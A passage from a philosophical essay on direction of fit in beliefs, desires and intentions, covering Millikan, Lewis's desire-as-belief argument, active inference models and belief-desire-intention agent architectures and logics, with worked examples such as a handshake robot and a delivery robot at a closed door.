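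Millikan says the call is more primitive than a belief or a desire, rather than a combination of the two. Separate beliefs and desires are useful only to an animal that can combine them and reason to an action. The call probably makes a chick go to the food without the chick first reasoning that there is food there, that it wants to eat, and that it should therefore go. Millikan expects that beliefs and desires evolved later, as specialised versions of states that originally both described the world and directed action.

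This suggests testing whether an animal can use one half of the state without the other. I can use my belief about the umbrella to keep dry or to work out whether Susan has returned it. If a bee could use the location of the nectar only to fly there, it would have no description separate from the instruction to go. Millikan mentions evidence that bees are less simple than the chick. They seem to have an inner map on which the dance marks the nectar, and a bee doesn't respond if the dance indicates a spot where it has previously found a large body of water. So a bee apparently compares the dance with what it already knows. Millikan still counts the mark on the map as a pushmi-pullyu representation, provided that bees use it only to fly to the nectar. That seems fair, but an animal that checks a signal before acting on it is closer to having beliefs than one that just responds.

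She also speculates about such states in monkeys and people. Certain cells in a monkey's brain fire both when it is about to pick up a small piece of food with its fingers and when it sees another monkey do so. One state may therefore both represent what the other monkey is doing and direct the observer's own hand, which would help explain imitation. However, the firing of the same cells doesn't establish this, because the rest of the brain may be doing something different in the two cases.

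Artiga raises a more general problem in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*. Teleosemantic theories, including Millikan's, explain what states represent by their biological functions. Artiga argues that the core claims of teleosemantics, combined with the claim that simple representations are pushmi-pullyu, imply that all representations are. My belief about the umbrella would then be directive as well, and the label would no longer distinguish my representations from a bee's. There would still be a difference between acting directly on a signal and reasoning from a belief and a desire, but Millikan would need another way to describe it.

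### Moral judgements and Lewis's equation

A woman who judges that she ought to visit a sick friend may be mistaken, as with any belief. Yet the judgement alone seems able to motivate her to go. Some philosophers therefore think that moral judgements are both beliefs and desires, and call them "besires". Smith objected that no state could have opposite directions of fit towards the same content. According to Laitinen, Price replied in *Defending desire-as-belief* (1989) that this rules out only a state that is both a belief that p and a desire that p. The woman's judgement has two contents, because she believes that visiting is right and wants to visit. Laitinen allows that such a state is possible.

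David Lewis has a different argument, which applies even if the state has two contents. In *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, Lewis (1999) imagines a philosophy department choosing between two candidates, Meane and Neiss. Neiss is your old friend and good company, while Meane is the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would be good, and an opponent of Hume says that this belief moved you against your desires. Lewis replies that you also had a "cold" desire to hire the best candidate, which moved you without enthusiasm.

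The opponent might answer that the cold desire is simply your belief that hiring Meane would be good. Lewis turned this idea into an equation. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, set out the background. Let A be the proposition that Meane is hired, and let A° (pronounced "A halo") be the proposition that hiring Meane would be good. C measures how confident you are in a proposition, from 0 to 1, and V measures how much you want it to be true, on the same scale. The thesis is that, for every proposition A and every rational person,

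V(A) = C(A°)

If you are 70 per cent confident that hiring Meane would be good, the strength of your desire to hire Meane is 0.7.

The difficulty arises when you learn something. In the standard theory, a rational person who learns that A is true changes her confidence in any other proposition to what it previously was conditional on A, a procedure called conditionalisation. C(A°|A) is her confidence that A is good, on the supposition that A is true. Lewis also assumes that learning that A is true does not change how much she values A. His reason is that V(A) is already an average over the various ways A could come true, weighted by how likely each would be if A were true. Learning that A is true leaves those weights as they were. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, call this assumption invariance and derive the problem in a few steps:

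1. Before you learn A, V(A) = C(A°).
2. After you learn A, your confidence in A° is C(A°|A). If the thesis still holds, this is also the new value of A.
3. By invariance, the new value of A is the same as the old one.
4. So C(A°|A) = C(A°).

The last line requires that learning whether Meane is hired should never affect your confidence that hiring Meane would be good. You may meet this requirement today, but you can easily stop meeting it. Suppose you give a probability of 1/4 to each of four possibilities: Meane is hired and this is good, Meane is hired and this is not good, Meane is not hired but it would have been good, and Meane is not hired and it would not have been good. Your confidence that hiring Meane would be good is 1/2, and it is still 1/2 given that Meane is hired.

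Then you learn only that the first possibility is false. The other three now have a probability of 1/3 each. Hiring Meane would be good in one of them, so by Lewis's equation you should want Meane hired to degree 1/3. But hiring Meane is not good in the only remaining possibility where it happens. If you then learned that Meane had been hired, your desire would have to fall from 1/3 to 0 just because you found out that it had come true, which violates invariance.

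Lewis's original proof used evidence that falls short of certainty and needed more algebra than the simpler version he published in 1996, which used ordinary conditionalisation. He concluded that a rational person who always satisfied the equation could not change her mind in the normal way, and that we should give up the equation. Hájek and Pettit point out that it doesn't help to require only that desire and belief be nearly equal, because the gap between them can be large. Lewis thought states that are "at once beliefs and desires" would amount to the same thing as a necessary connection between the two, so his result is also a problem for besires that fit his equation.

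### Ways to keep the connection

Price proposed a different equation, V(A) = C(A°|A), which sets your desire for A equal to your confidence that A is good, supposing that A is true. In the example, your desire to have Meane hired falls to 0 as soon as you rule out the first possibility, and learning that Meane has been hired does not change it further. Invariance holds because supposing that A is true makes no difference once you have learned that it is.

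Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, reconstructs Lewis's answer to Price. Lewis thought Price's equation amounted to V(A) = C(G|A), where G is the proposition that something objectively good happens. On this view, all rational people ultimately want the same thing and differ only in their beliefs about how to get it. Lewis said this was the wrong kind of opposition to Hume and did not try to refute it. Campbell replies on Price's behalf that G could differ from one person to another. Whether or not G differs, a necessary connection between belief and desire survives, though not the one Lewis attacked.

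Campbell also argues that the original equation, together with Lewis's own principles, implies that C(A°) is always a conditional probability, namely your confidence that things are good, given A. Lewis could not then treat A and A° as independent propositions, as he does when he divides up the possibilities. But this may not save the equation, since Lewis argued in the 1970s that no proposition's probability can always match a conditional probability. Campbell admits that Lewis could use this result here, although it is controversial and would be a different argument.

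Hájek and Pettit let A° change instead. In some theories, "A is good" means something like "I approve of A", so the proposition it expresses changes with the speaker and with the speaker's attitudes. When you learn something, your old A° gets a new probability, but your desire now has to match the probability of a new A°. Lewis considered this too easy, because we can find a proposition with the right probability for almost any desire. Hájek and Pettit answer that established ethical theories explain why A° changes. For example, if the right action is the one with the best expected results, which action "right" picks out depends on the agent's beliefs.

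This reply makes moral disagreement harder to understand. If "good" means that I approve, you and I don't contradict each other when I call something good and you deny it. Hájek and Pettit say we can still have reason to argue if we assume our minds work alike, because a difference in our attitudes then suggests that one of us has gone wrong. Many people who think moral judgements are beliefs would find this insufficient, since they take the two judgements to be about the same fact.

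Bradley and List reject invariance in the cases that cause trouble. What you learned about Meane was partly about what is good, so it is unsurprising that your values changed. They show that the equation and invariance can both hold if facts about what happens are probabilistically independent of facts about what is good, and you learn only the first kind. Bradley and List see no reason to expect invariance if the two kinds of fact are correlated. Someone who is poor at sprinting and good at the high jump may prefer that a decathlon reward jumping. If she learned that she would sprint well, she might prefer that it reward sprinting instead. This seems the best reply to Lewis's argument as it stands, because the argument depends on evidence that links A with A°, and such evidence can reasonably change what a person wants.

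*Desire as belief* also treats goodness as all or nothing, whereas most good things are good to some degree. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, refute every version of the thesis with only two levels of goodness, without assuming invariance. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed that a rational person desires a thing to the extent of its expected goodness, which depends on how good it might be and how likely each level of goodness is. Broome thinks that followers and opponents of Hume should both accept this, so it doesn't show that desires are beliefs. Broome's proposal may not be secure either, because Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proves that it can hold together with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases. Bradley and Stefánsson show that desire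 can still be closely tied to expected goodness, but only if the contents of propositions about value are not fixed, which is close to what Hájek and Pettit suggested.

### Desires as beliefs about reasons

Alex Gregory thinks that all desires are beliefs. In *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, he says that to want to do something is to believe that you have a reason to do it. If I have lost my scarf and believe that this is a reason to buy another, I want to buy one. The reason need not be moral. In a summary of his 2021 book, Gregory (2022) gives a broader version of the view, on which to want something to be the case is to believe that you have a reason to bring it about.

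On this view, wanting to buy a scarf has both directions of fit, but towards different contents. The desire is supposed to match the fact that I have a reason to buy a scarf, and the world is supposed to match the desire by my buying one. Laitinen's argument therefore does not apply. Gregory leaves Lewis's objection for another occasion, but the view doesn't obviously imply Lewis's equation. I can be certain that I have a reason to buy a scarf but think it is a weak one, and Gregory would then expect my desire to be weak.

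The view explains why desires respond to evidence. If I offer you a spare plane ticket to China and ask whether you want it, you will think about the sights, the food and the weather. Gregory also describes seeing a trailer that made *The King's Speech* look excruciatingly dull, but wanting to see the film after friends and reviewers said it was excellent. The film still looked dull to him, which counts against a rival theory that to want something is for it to seem good to you.

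Some people seem to have the belief without the desire. Sally, for example, knows she has very good reasons to stop smoking but carries on. Gregory says that she does want to stop, which is why her situation is frustrating, but that her desire fails to motivate her. He compares such a desire to beer, which has the power to make people drunk but doesn't always do so. Other people seem to have the desire without the belief. Amy, a heroin addict, craves the drug but thinks she has very little reason to take it. Gregory suggests that her weak desire may motivate her far more than it should, or that she may be driven by a compulsion, which is not a desire.

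Gregory can describe apparent counterexamples in ways that fit his view, but this makes the view hard to test. When a person believes she has a reason to act but feels no inclination to, Gregory says she has a desire that isn't working, while a follower of Hume would say she has no desire. When she is strongly drawn to something she sees almost no reason to do, he can call the attraction a compulsion. He must also say either that a cat has some minimal grasp of reasons or that it has only drives that resemble desires. If he says that bees have only such drives, he and Millikan need not disagree, since she also thinks bees can manage without the kind of desires humans have.

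### Intentions as beliefs about what one will do

People who do something unintentionally seem to lack what Anscombe called practical knowledge of what they are doing. In an example by Kieran Setiya, a man humming Beethoven's Ninth has no idea that he is driving his wife crazy, so he is not doing it intentionally. Setiya and Velleman go further than Anscombe and identify an intention with a belief about what one will do.

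In *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, Clark uses a fictional boxer, Maggie Fitzgerald, to illustrate how a belief could be an intention. In the first case, Maggie concludes that she will go down in the third round because she has never lasted three full rounds against tonight's opponent. In the second, she reaches the same conclusion because she has decided to accept a gambler's offer of money to lose in that round. In Velleman's terms, the first belief is receptive, because she is trying to reflect the truth, and the second is directive, because she is trying to create it. On Velleman's view, the second belief is her intention.

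If Maggie is still standing after the third round, both beliefs are false, and if she had taken the money, she would also have failed to do what she decided to do. The directive belief therefore seems to have both directions of fit towards the same content, that she goes down in the third round, which Laitinen says is impossible. Velleman can reply that it has only the mind-to-world direction, like any other belief, and is unusual only in helping to make itself true. Laitinen draws the same distinction for declarations.

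Laitinen's argument is a bigger problem for Millikan, who thinks that intentions are probably pushmi-pullyu states and that, unlike those of the bee dance, their two contents coincide. She reasons that, to guide a person's actions, the brain already has to represent what that person is going to do. The person also has to take this future into account when she makes further plans, and storing it twice would be wasteful. The two uses need not require conflicting changes. Before the third round, Maggie can still make her plan come true, and afterwards she can only correct her belief about what happened. But this suggests that one stored representation has two uses, each with its own direction of fit, rather than one use with both.

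Donald Davidson described a case that is hard to explain if intentions are beliefs. A man presses hard as he writes, intending to make ten legible carbon copies, but doubts that the pressure will reach the bottom sheet. If all ten are legible, he has surely made them intentionally, although he never believed that he would. His desire for ten copies explains his effort, and no belief in success seems necessary.

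A defender of Velleman could borrow an idea from Bratman's video game example and say that the man intended only to try for ten copies, and believed only that he was trying. But he might have planned his afternoon around making the ten copies, as people do with things they intend. Clark answers that someone can hold a directive belief with little conviction. He discusses a similar case from Bratman, in which someone intends to stop at a bookstore on the way home but knows that he tends to forget such things once he is on his bicycle. Asked whether he will stop, the cyclist might say "That's the plan". Clark thinks the cyclist has a weak directive belief that he will stop and no receptive belief either way.

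This stretches the idea of belief. Clark defines believing something as representing it as true in such a way that you are in error if it is false. If only nine copies are legible, the man has failed at what he was doing, but it is less clear that he was in error about how many he would make, since he had suspected all along that it might be nine. Clark could reply that even a hunch can be wrong, but the man didn't have a hunch that he would succeed.

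Believing that you will do something may not be enough for intending to do it. In an example Clark takes from Sarah Paul, Anna thinks about her reputation and her children and decides to end her affair. Anyone who knew how strongly she felt about her lover and how much she loathed her husband would see that she was never going to try. Clark argues that she believes she will end the affair but doesn't intend to. He concludes that an intention requires a belief without being one, just as a planet must have a star to orbit but is not even partly a star. He adds that if I intend to sleep in the parlour and end up in the attic, my belief about where I would sleep was false, but my intention was only unfulfilled.

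Clark holds that this case involves two states, an intention with one direction of fit and a belief with the other, rather than a single state with both. Paul objects that the belief would have no support, since it doesn't rest on evidence that the person will act. Clark replies that its support comes from the advantages of acting, such as the money that Maggie could spend on her mother's prescriptions. For an ordinary belief this would be wishful thinking, because the usefulness of money is no evidence that she will lose the fight. Such support makes sense only if she can decide for herself whether to lose, and then her "belief" is supported by reasons for a decision and could just as well be part of one.

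## Predictions that guide both perception and action

Velleman holds that an intention is a belief that helps to make itself true. Some neuroscientists explain ordinary bodily movement in a similar way. They propose that when a woman reaches for a mug, her brain predicts the sensations of already holding it. The prediction doesn't match the signals from her hand, which is still by her side. Her brain could remove the mismatch by giving up the prediction, but instead her reflexes move her arm until the prediction comes true.

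This account of movement belongs to active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others. The theory holds that the brain constantly predicts the signals it will receive and works to reduce prediction error, the difference between predicted and actual signals. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) explains that the brain can do this by revising the prediction or by changing the world. These are the two directions of fit, but here a single kind of state, the prediction, seems to have both.

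Precision, the weight given to a prediction or signal based on its estimated reliability, determines whether the prediction or the world changes. *Trust as Extended Control* (2021) compares precision to the Kalman gain, which engineers use to determine how far a new measurement should shift an estimate. Someone going downstairs in the dark gives more weight to her memory of the stairs than to her eyes. For someone to reach a mug, the prediction that she is holding it must outweigh the evidence that she isn't.

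### A robot that shakes hands

Suppose an engineer builds a robot to shake hands. It starts with an expectation, or prior, that the grip will have a strength of 10 on some scale. With the other person's hand at rest, the grip would be 4. The robot can change the grip it feels, s, by squeezing, and it can also revise its estimate of the grip, m. It settles on the values that minimise

½[k(s − 4)² + a(s − m)² + b(m − 10)²]

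The first term measures how far the grip has moved from 4, the second how far the estimate differs from what the robot feels, and the third how far the estimate has moved from the prior. The weight k represents the other hand's resistance, a is the precision of the felt signal, and b is the precision of the prior. At the minimum, a tiny change in s or m makes no difference to the total, so

- k(s − 4) + a(s − m) = 0
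- a(m − s) + b(m − 10) = 0

If k and a are both 1, the first equation puts the grip halfway between 4 and the estimate, and the second then gives m = (4 + 20b)/(1 + 2b). The table shows the results for three strengths of prior.

| Weight of the prior, b | Felt grip, s | Estimate, m | Rise in grip from 4 | Fall in estimate from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
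| 10 | 6.9 | 9.7 | 2.9 | 0.3 |

With a weak prior, the robot gives a limp handshake and mostly revises its estimate, as a believer should. With a strong prior, it squeezes harder and barely revises the estimate. At an intermediate strength, the estimate and the grip change by the same amount. Direction of fit is therefore a matter of degree here, and the engineer can adjust it by changing b.

Laitinen argued that a state with both directions of fit would never settle, because correcting both sides of a mismatch produces a new one. The robot corrects both its estimate and its grip, yet it settles because each correction closes only part of the gap. This is possible because a grip can become slightly firmer, whereas an item on a shopping list is either crossed off or not. The formula doesn't determine whether the estimate or the grip is at fault, which was Laitinen's other question.

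A real robot behaves much like this. Sawada, Ohata and Tani (2023), in *Human-Robot Kinaesthetic Interaction Based on Free Energy Principle*, trained a neural network to move the arms of the humanoid robot Torobo in four repeating patterns, switching between them with set probabilities. An experimenter then held both arms and tried to push the robot into a different pattern. A parameter w, corresponding to b, controlled how closely the network's running estimates had to follow its prior.

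The experimenter needed more force when w was 0.1 than when it was 0.01. Torobo's motors push each joint towards its predicted angle, so a prediction that hardly changes produces more resistance. In preliminary tests with w above 0.1, the experimenter had great difficulty starting a change and just followed the robot's movements. Even with w at 0.01, switches that Torobo had not learned took more force than those it had learned, and 6 of 30 attempts at the unlearned switches failed.

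Sawada and colleagues describe a larger w as a stronger intention. The value of w does measure how strongly the robot resists a push, which is close to Michael Smith's idea that beliefs and desires differ in what they tend to do when the world doesn't match them. But a strong prior need not resemble a desire or an intention. Fred, who remains sure that it won't rain as storm clouds gather, has a very strong prior but may be hoping for rain.

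### Whether a desire is just a strong prediction

The philosopher Andy Clark thinks that desires are predictions that cause actions. On this view, as Yon and colleagues describe it, a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects to press it, and it expects this because it expects not to be hungry in the future. *Hierarchical Active Inference* expresses this idea mathematically, equating the incentive value of an outcome with the logarithm of its prior probability, so that wanting an outcome means assigning it a high probability in advance.

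The theory is attractive because one principle would explain perception, movement and motivation. But if brains work only to reduce prediction error, it is unclear why people don't sit in a dark, silent room, where they could predict everything. Defenders answer that people persistently expect certain things of their own bodies, such as a full stomach. In a dark room this expectation would soon be wrong, and they could make it right only by going out to eat. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, call such prioritised predictions "first priors".

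Shea (2013) replies in *Perception versus action* that an expectation like this is really a goal. If blood sugar is too low, the body can't remove the error by expecting less sugar, so the person has to eat. Perception and action may use the same computation, but in perception the prediction changes to match the signal, while in action it stays fixed until the signal changes. Shea allows that there may be many cases in between. So the handshake robot isn't a counterexample to his view, because the top and bottom rows of the table still differ.

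He also asks what determines which predictions change and which stay fixed. For the handshake robot, an engineer determined this by choosing b. *Predictive-Coding-Based Autonomous Regulation of Internally Generated and Externally Coupled Processing* (2026) proposes having a humanoid robot switch between preset weights on its own, according to how much prediction error has built up recently. Making a prediction's weight depend on its past errors is sensible for beliefs but would be a bad rule for hunger, because a person who has gone without food for two days should not start to want it less.

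Yon and colleagues object that a single prediction can't be a belief and a desire at the same time. The woman reaching for the mug wants her hand to be on it and knows that it isn't there yet. Precision can't account for both the desire and the belief, because giving the prediction more weight means giving less weight to the evidence against it. The handshake robot with the strong prior has this problem, since it senses a grip of 6.9 but estimates 9.7. If the estimate is its belief about the grip, the belief is badly wrong, and if the estimate is a goal, the robot has no accurate belief about the grip.

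People can also correct a reaching movement when something knocks their arm off course, which suggests that they keep track of where the arm is. *Active inference and speech motor control* raises the same difficulty for speech. This evidence is limited, though, because a thermostat corrects the temperature of a room using only an error signal. It is harder to explain with one prediction how the woman could say where her hand is while she is still reaching.

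Some people with addictions feel driven to take a drug that they expect to give them no pleasure. Yon and colleagues think such cases also require us to distinguish beliefs from desires. Clark could answer that these people make two predictions, that they will take the drug and that they won't enjoy it. But he would need to explain why the first prediction is so strong when they expect no pleasure from the drug.

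*Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, by Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, describes the philosopher Colin Klein's objection about learning. The prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" can make someone drink only if it withstands contrary evidence. Otherwise, she would learn from a long thirst that she doesn't drink when thirsty. Yet if she learns that the water is contaminated, she should drop the prediction at once. The prediction could include an exception for contaminated water, but it would need countless other exceptions too. If she has desires separate from her predictions, she can just stop wanting the water.

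### Separate terms for preference and belief

These objections apply to theories that rely on predictions alone. Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) reply in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology* that many active inference models include more than predictions. They distinguish models of movement from models of decisions. A model of how an arm reaches a mug doesn't need to include a desire, because wanting coffee is separate from controlling the muscles. Models of decisions, however, contain terms for what an agent wants and how much it wants it. Smith and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated agent that leaves a dark room for different reasons.

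The decision models let an agent compare policies, which are sequences of actions. They give each policy a score called expected free energy, and a lower score is better. In a common version,

expected free energy = risk + ambiguity

Risk measures how far the outcomes the agent predicts from a policy differ from the outcomes it prefers. We calculate risk by multiplying each outcome's predicted probability q by ln(q/p), where p is the outcome's probability under the agent's preferences, and adding up the results. Ambiguity is higher when the signals the agent would receive are a poor guide to its situation.

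Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers seeing red but has only ever seen blue. Suppose its preferences assign 0.9 to red and 0.1 to blue, and it predicts blue with probability 0.9 if it stays where it is and 0.5 if it enters an unexplored room. The risk of staying is about 1.76 and the risk of exploring is about 0.51, so exploring is better if the ambiguity is equal. If the agent instead assigns 0.9 to blue and 0.1 to red, and its predictions don't change, the risk of staying falls to 0 while the risk of exploring is still 0.51, so the agent should stay.

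The agent stores its beliefs about the world in two tables of probabilities, which modellers label A and B, and its preferences in a third table, C. Junker and colleagues point out that the standard rules for learning from observation update A and B but not C. The agent can therefore learn that its surroundings are blue and still prefer red. Junker and colleagues conclude that such an agent has distinct beliefs and desires, as Hume's followers require.

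Friston and his colleagues have described preferences as prior beliefs about what an agent will observe. Junker and colleagues answer that "belief" in this technical sense just means a probability distribution, which can have either direction of fit depending on how the agent uses it. This seems right, because writing a shopping list in the same notation as the detective's record doesn't turn it into a record. But accepting this defence means giving up the claim that one kind of state explains everything, which was much of the theory's original appeal.

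Not everyone has accepted this. In *Born to act*, Krupnik (2025) still argues that the division between belief and desire is unnecessary, and defines desire as a series of inferences that ends with the precision of particular policies. By contrast, in *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), including Friston, explicitly adopt the division, treating estimates of hidden states as beliefs and prior preferences as desires.

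### Changing what an agent wants

If preference and precision are different, changing one should have different effects from changing the other. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a simulated agent on a grid of 36 squares. The agent has to maintain its levels of food, water and oxygen, and it dies if any of them falls too low. Drinking puts it underwater, where it loses oxygen.

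The researchers helped the agent in two ways. They made the signals about its most urgent need more precise and the signals about its other needs less precise. (This is like raising *a* in the handshake formula, not *b*.) They also strengthened its preference for food when it was hungry and for water when it was thirsty. On the first 11 layouts of the grid, the agent survived for an average of 56 per cent of a 120-step episode with neither change, 83 per cent with the change in precision alone, 67 per cent with stronger preferences alone and 94 per cent with both.

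The result for preferences alone was too uncertain to show a benefit. On 72 further layouts, both kinds of help improved survival on average, and together they improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. On the first layouts, precision mainly sharpened the agent's estimates of its needs, while preferences kept its most endangered need further from the lethal limit. These effects were not fully separate, because on the further layouts preferences also made the agent less certain about its needs.

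Preferences affected learning too, although they do not appear in the learning rule. An agent with stronger preferences experienced a narrower range of bodily states, so it learned little about the rest. Similarly, in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) found that agents given intermediate goals on the way to a final one performed best at reaching their destination but learned less about how their actions changed the environment. Preferences can affect learning without being a kind of belief, because they affect what an agent does and therefore what it observes. For example, someone who only ever wants to visit one shop will know little about the others.

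An agent can also get its goals from beliefs about someone else's desires. *Active Inference for Interaction-Mediated Control of a High-Dimensional Robotic Arm* (2026) proposes a system that asks a user questions to reduce its uncertainty about the user's preferences, then moves a robotic arm accordingly. When the system fails, the fault may lie in its estimate of those preferences or, if the estimate is right, in the arm's movement.

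These models are less useful as accounts of intention. The agents that Torresan and colleagues describe recalculate the probability of every policy at each time step and then choose an action. Such an agent may follow the same policy for a long time, but only because that policy is the most probable each time it recalculates. Nina would be like this agent if she took the bus to the theatre and asked herself at every stop whether she would rather be at the concert.

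## How belief-desire-intention programs work and what they represent

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) program stores its decisions separately from its beliefs and its desires or goals. Once it has chosen a course of action, it acts on that choice until it has a reason to stop, so it doesn't have to weigh every policy at every step.

In 1988, Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack outlined a design of this kind based on Bratman's theory of intention. It later became known as IRMA, short for Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture. Cariani lists its four data structures: beliefs, desires, intentions organised into plans, and a library of all the plans the agent knows about. One part of the program looks for ways to carry out the plans the agent has already adopted. A filter removes options that conflict with those plans, and another part deliberates about the rest. The design doesn't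 specify how deliberation should compare options.

Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky used a similar design in their Procedural Reasoning System. Its first application was detecting faults on NASA's Space Shuttle, according to *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel 2005). Such programs normally follow plans written by people and do not learn new ones. Georgeff thought that learning was sometimes undesirable, for example in an air-traffic control system that might change its behaviour while running. Rao and Georgeff developed a logic for BDI agents in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), and in 1995 they published a simplified version of the loop that such programs run.

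### A robot at a closed door

Suppose a robot is taking a parcel to an office at the end of a corridor. It has stored the belief that the corridor door is open, but someone has shut the door. The table shows the robot's next pass through the loop.

| Step | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Sense | The laser scanner reports that the door is closed. |
| Revise beliefs | The program replaces "door open" with "door closed" in its belief store. The goal of delivering the parcel stays as it was. |
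| Generate options | The plan library contains three ways past a closed door: press the opener button, go round by the lift, or wait. The program rules out the lift because the detour would make the robot miss a collection it already intends to make at three. |
| Choose | The program compares pressing the button with waiting, and selects pressing because it is faster. |
| Add to intentions | The program stores "door open" as a step towards the delivery, with "press the button" as the means. |
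| Execute | The robot moves its arm towards the button, and the program returns to sensing. |

Engineers say that the robot believes the door is closed when its belief store contains that sentence, and they use "goal" and "intention" in a similar way. In the next round, the program normally checks for new reports and carries on with the next movement, without re-evaluating whether to deliver the parcel or whether pressing the button is the best way past the door. At the end of each round, it removes any goals and intentions that it has achieved or can no longer achieve.

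### Cohen and Levesque's definitions

The loop specifies how a program handles its intentions, but it doesn't define what having an intention means. In *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), Cohen and Levesque defined intention in terms of belief, goals, time and action. They wanted the definitions to serve as specifications for artificial agents and as an approximate theory of human action.

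Their main building block is the persistent goal, a goal that the agent won't give up too soon. In a simplified form of the notation that Creel gives, with p for what the agent wants to be the case, it reads:

PGOAL(p) ≡ GOAL(later p) ∧ BEL(¬p) ∧ [BEL(p) ∨ BEL(never p) comes before ¬GOAL(later p)]

An agent has a persistent goal that p if it has the goal that p will be true later, believes that p is false now, and will not give up the goal before it believes either that p is true or that p will never be true. For example, a robot with a persistent goal that the door be open believes that the door is not open now, and will keep the goal at least until it believes that the door is open or never will be.

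An intention to perform an action a is a special kind of persistent goal:

INTEND(a) ≡ PGOAL(DONE[BEL(HAPPENS(a))?; a])

The question mark means that the condition before it must hold at that moment, and the semicolon means "and then". So the agent has the persistent goal of having done a immediately after believing that a was about to happen. The definition requires this belief because people can do what they intended by accident.

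Cohen and Levesque give a second definition for intending a result, such as an open door. The agent must have a persistent goal of having done something after which the result holds. Just before acting, the agent must believe that something it is about to do will produce the result, and must accept that the action it actually takes may be the one that produces it.

### Rao and Georgeff's branching futures

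Rao and Georgeff agree with Bratman that intentions do not reduce to beliefs and desires, so their logic has three separate operators, BEL, GOAL and INTEND. The logic represents each way the world might be as a tree with one past and many possible futures. The branches of a tree are the choices open to the agent, and there are several trees because the agent may not know which way the world actually is.

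Suppose the robot doesn't know whether the lift is working. Its beliefs allow two trees, one with a working lift and one with a broken lift. In each tree it can press the button, go to the lift or return to the depot. Its goal trees are smaller because they leave out any branch on which the parcel never arrives. Both leave out returning to the depot, and the tree with the broken lift also leaves out going to the lift. Its intention trees are smaller still, containing only the branch on which it presses the button.

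The three operators have parallel definitions:

- BEL(φ) holds if φ is true in every tree that the agent's beliefs allow.
- GOAL(φ) holds if φ is true in every tree that its goals select.
- INTEND(φ) holds if φ is true in every tree that its intentions select.

Something is "optional" if it happens on at least one branch from the present moment, and "inevitable" if it happens on all of them. The robot believes delivering the parcel is optional, because it could still go back to the depot. It intends that delivery be inevitable, because every branch it has committed to ends at the office.

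Goals in this logic are narrower than desires, because they must be consistent with one another and the agent must believe it could achieve them. Under the axiom INTEND(does(e)) → does(e), an agent that intends a single basic action e does it, where "does" covers failed attempts as well as successes. Rao and Georgeff point out that a successful bank robbery, a failed one and one that nobody attempts have different consequences, so a logic of action has to distinguish them.

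### The same sentence in two stores

Before the robot reached the corridor, its belief store contained "door open". Suppose it also had the goal of keeping the door open for a colleague, so that its goal store contained the same sentence. The scanner's report would have removed the sentence only from the belief store. This difference comes from the code, not the sentence. The code uses sensor reports to overwrite beliefs, and it searches the plan library for ways to make goals true. If an engineer swapped the names of the two stores without changing how the code used them, the robot would behave just as before.

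This is no objection to BDI programs, since Anscombe's shopper and detective can also end up with identical lists that differ only in how the two men use them. The robot also fits Michael Smith's definitions of belief and desire better than many people do. It loses its belief that the door is open when its scanner detects a closed door, whereas Fred keeps believing that it won't rain even under storm clouds.

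Direction of fit is harder to find in the logic. BEL, GOAL and INTEND have the same kind of truth condition, so the difference has to come from the axioms. Rao and Georgeff describe a "competent" agent, whose beliefs are always true, with the axiom BEL(φ) → φ. The axiom for intentions, under which any basic action the agent intends takes place, has the same form. Neither axiom specifies whether the state had to match the world or the world had to match the state.

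Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal does better, because its definition describes what happens over time. The agent keeps the goal that p while believing that p is false, which is roughly how Smith distinguishes a desire from a belief. But their basic GOAL operator is not much like desire. Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), in *BDI Logics*, rename it "preference" and note that an agent convinced that something is true must also prefer it to be true. This is because the agent chooses among the futures it believes possible, so whatever is true in all of them is also true in the ones it chooses. A robot that believes the door is closed therefore has the "goal" that it be closed now, though it can also have the goal that it be open in a minute. The world-to-mind direction appears only in the definition of a persistent goal, which adds that the agent believes p is false and has the goal that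 p be true later.

Using these terms for a program can also lead people to expect too much of it. Bridewell argues in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or “Intending” to Improve Cognitive Systems* that a logic can capture some features of intention without capturing everything people expect of it. If a person finds a door she can't open, we expect her to ask for help, find a tool or learn how the lock works. The robot can do these things only if its plan library or some other part of the program provides for them.

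### When a passer-by opens the door

While the robot is moving its arm towards the button, a passer-by pulls the door open. The scanner detects the open door, and the program removes "door open" from its list of things to bring about. By Searle's causal condition, the robot's desire is satisfied, but the robot has not carried out its intention to open the door.

This hardly matters to the person waiting for the parcel, and it would be pointless for the robot to shut the door and start again. Meyer and colleagues give a similar example of a student who comes back to the dorms late at night without a key. He plans to climb over the wall, but another student arrives and opens the door. He drops his plan, though he could still carry it out, because it no longer serves any purpose. Cohen and Levesque's full definition of a persistent goal allows for this by adding another condition under which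 the agent may give up the goal.

It is a mistake to record the student's climb, or the robot's opening of the door, only as a success. If engineers use the robot's records to find out how often the button works, helpful passers-by will make a broken button look reliable.

Rao and Georgeff's rules do not separate the two kinds of success. In all their types of agent, an intention can end when the agent believes the intended result holds, whoever produced it. They prove that, under certain conditions, a committed agent will eventually believe it has succeeded, but admit that this follows "independent of whether or not the agent acts intentionally". They then prove a similar theorem for an agent that performs only intended actions and keeps its beliefs about where those actions will lead. This proof involves intentional action but still doesn't require the agent's action to have caused the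 result.

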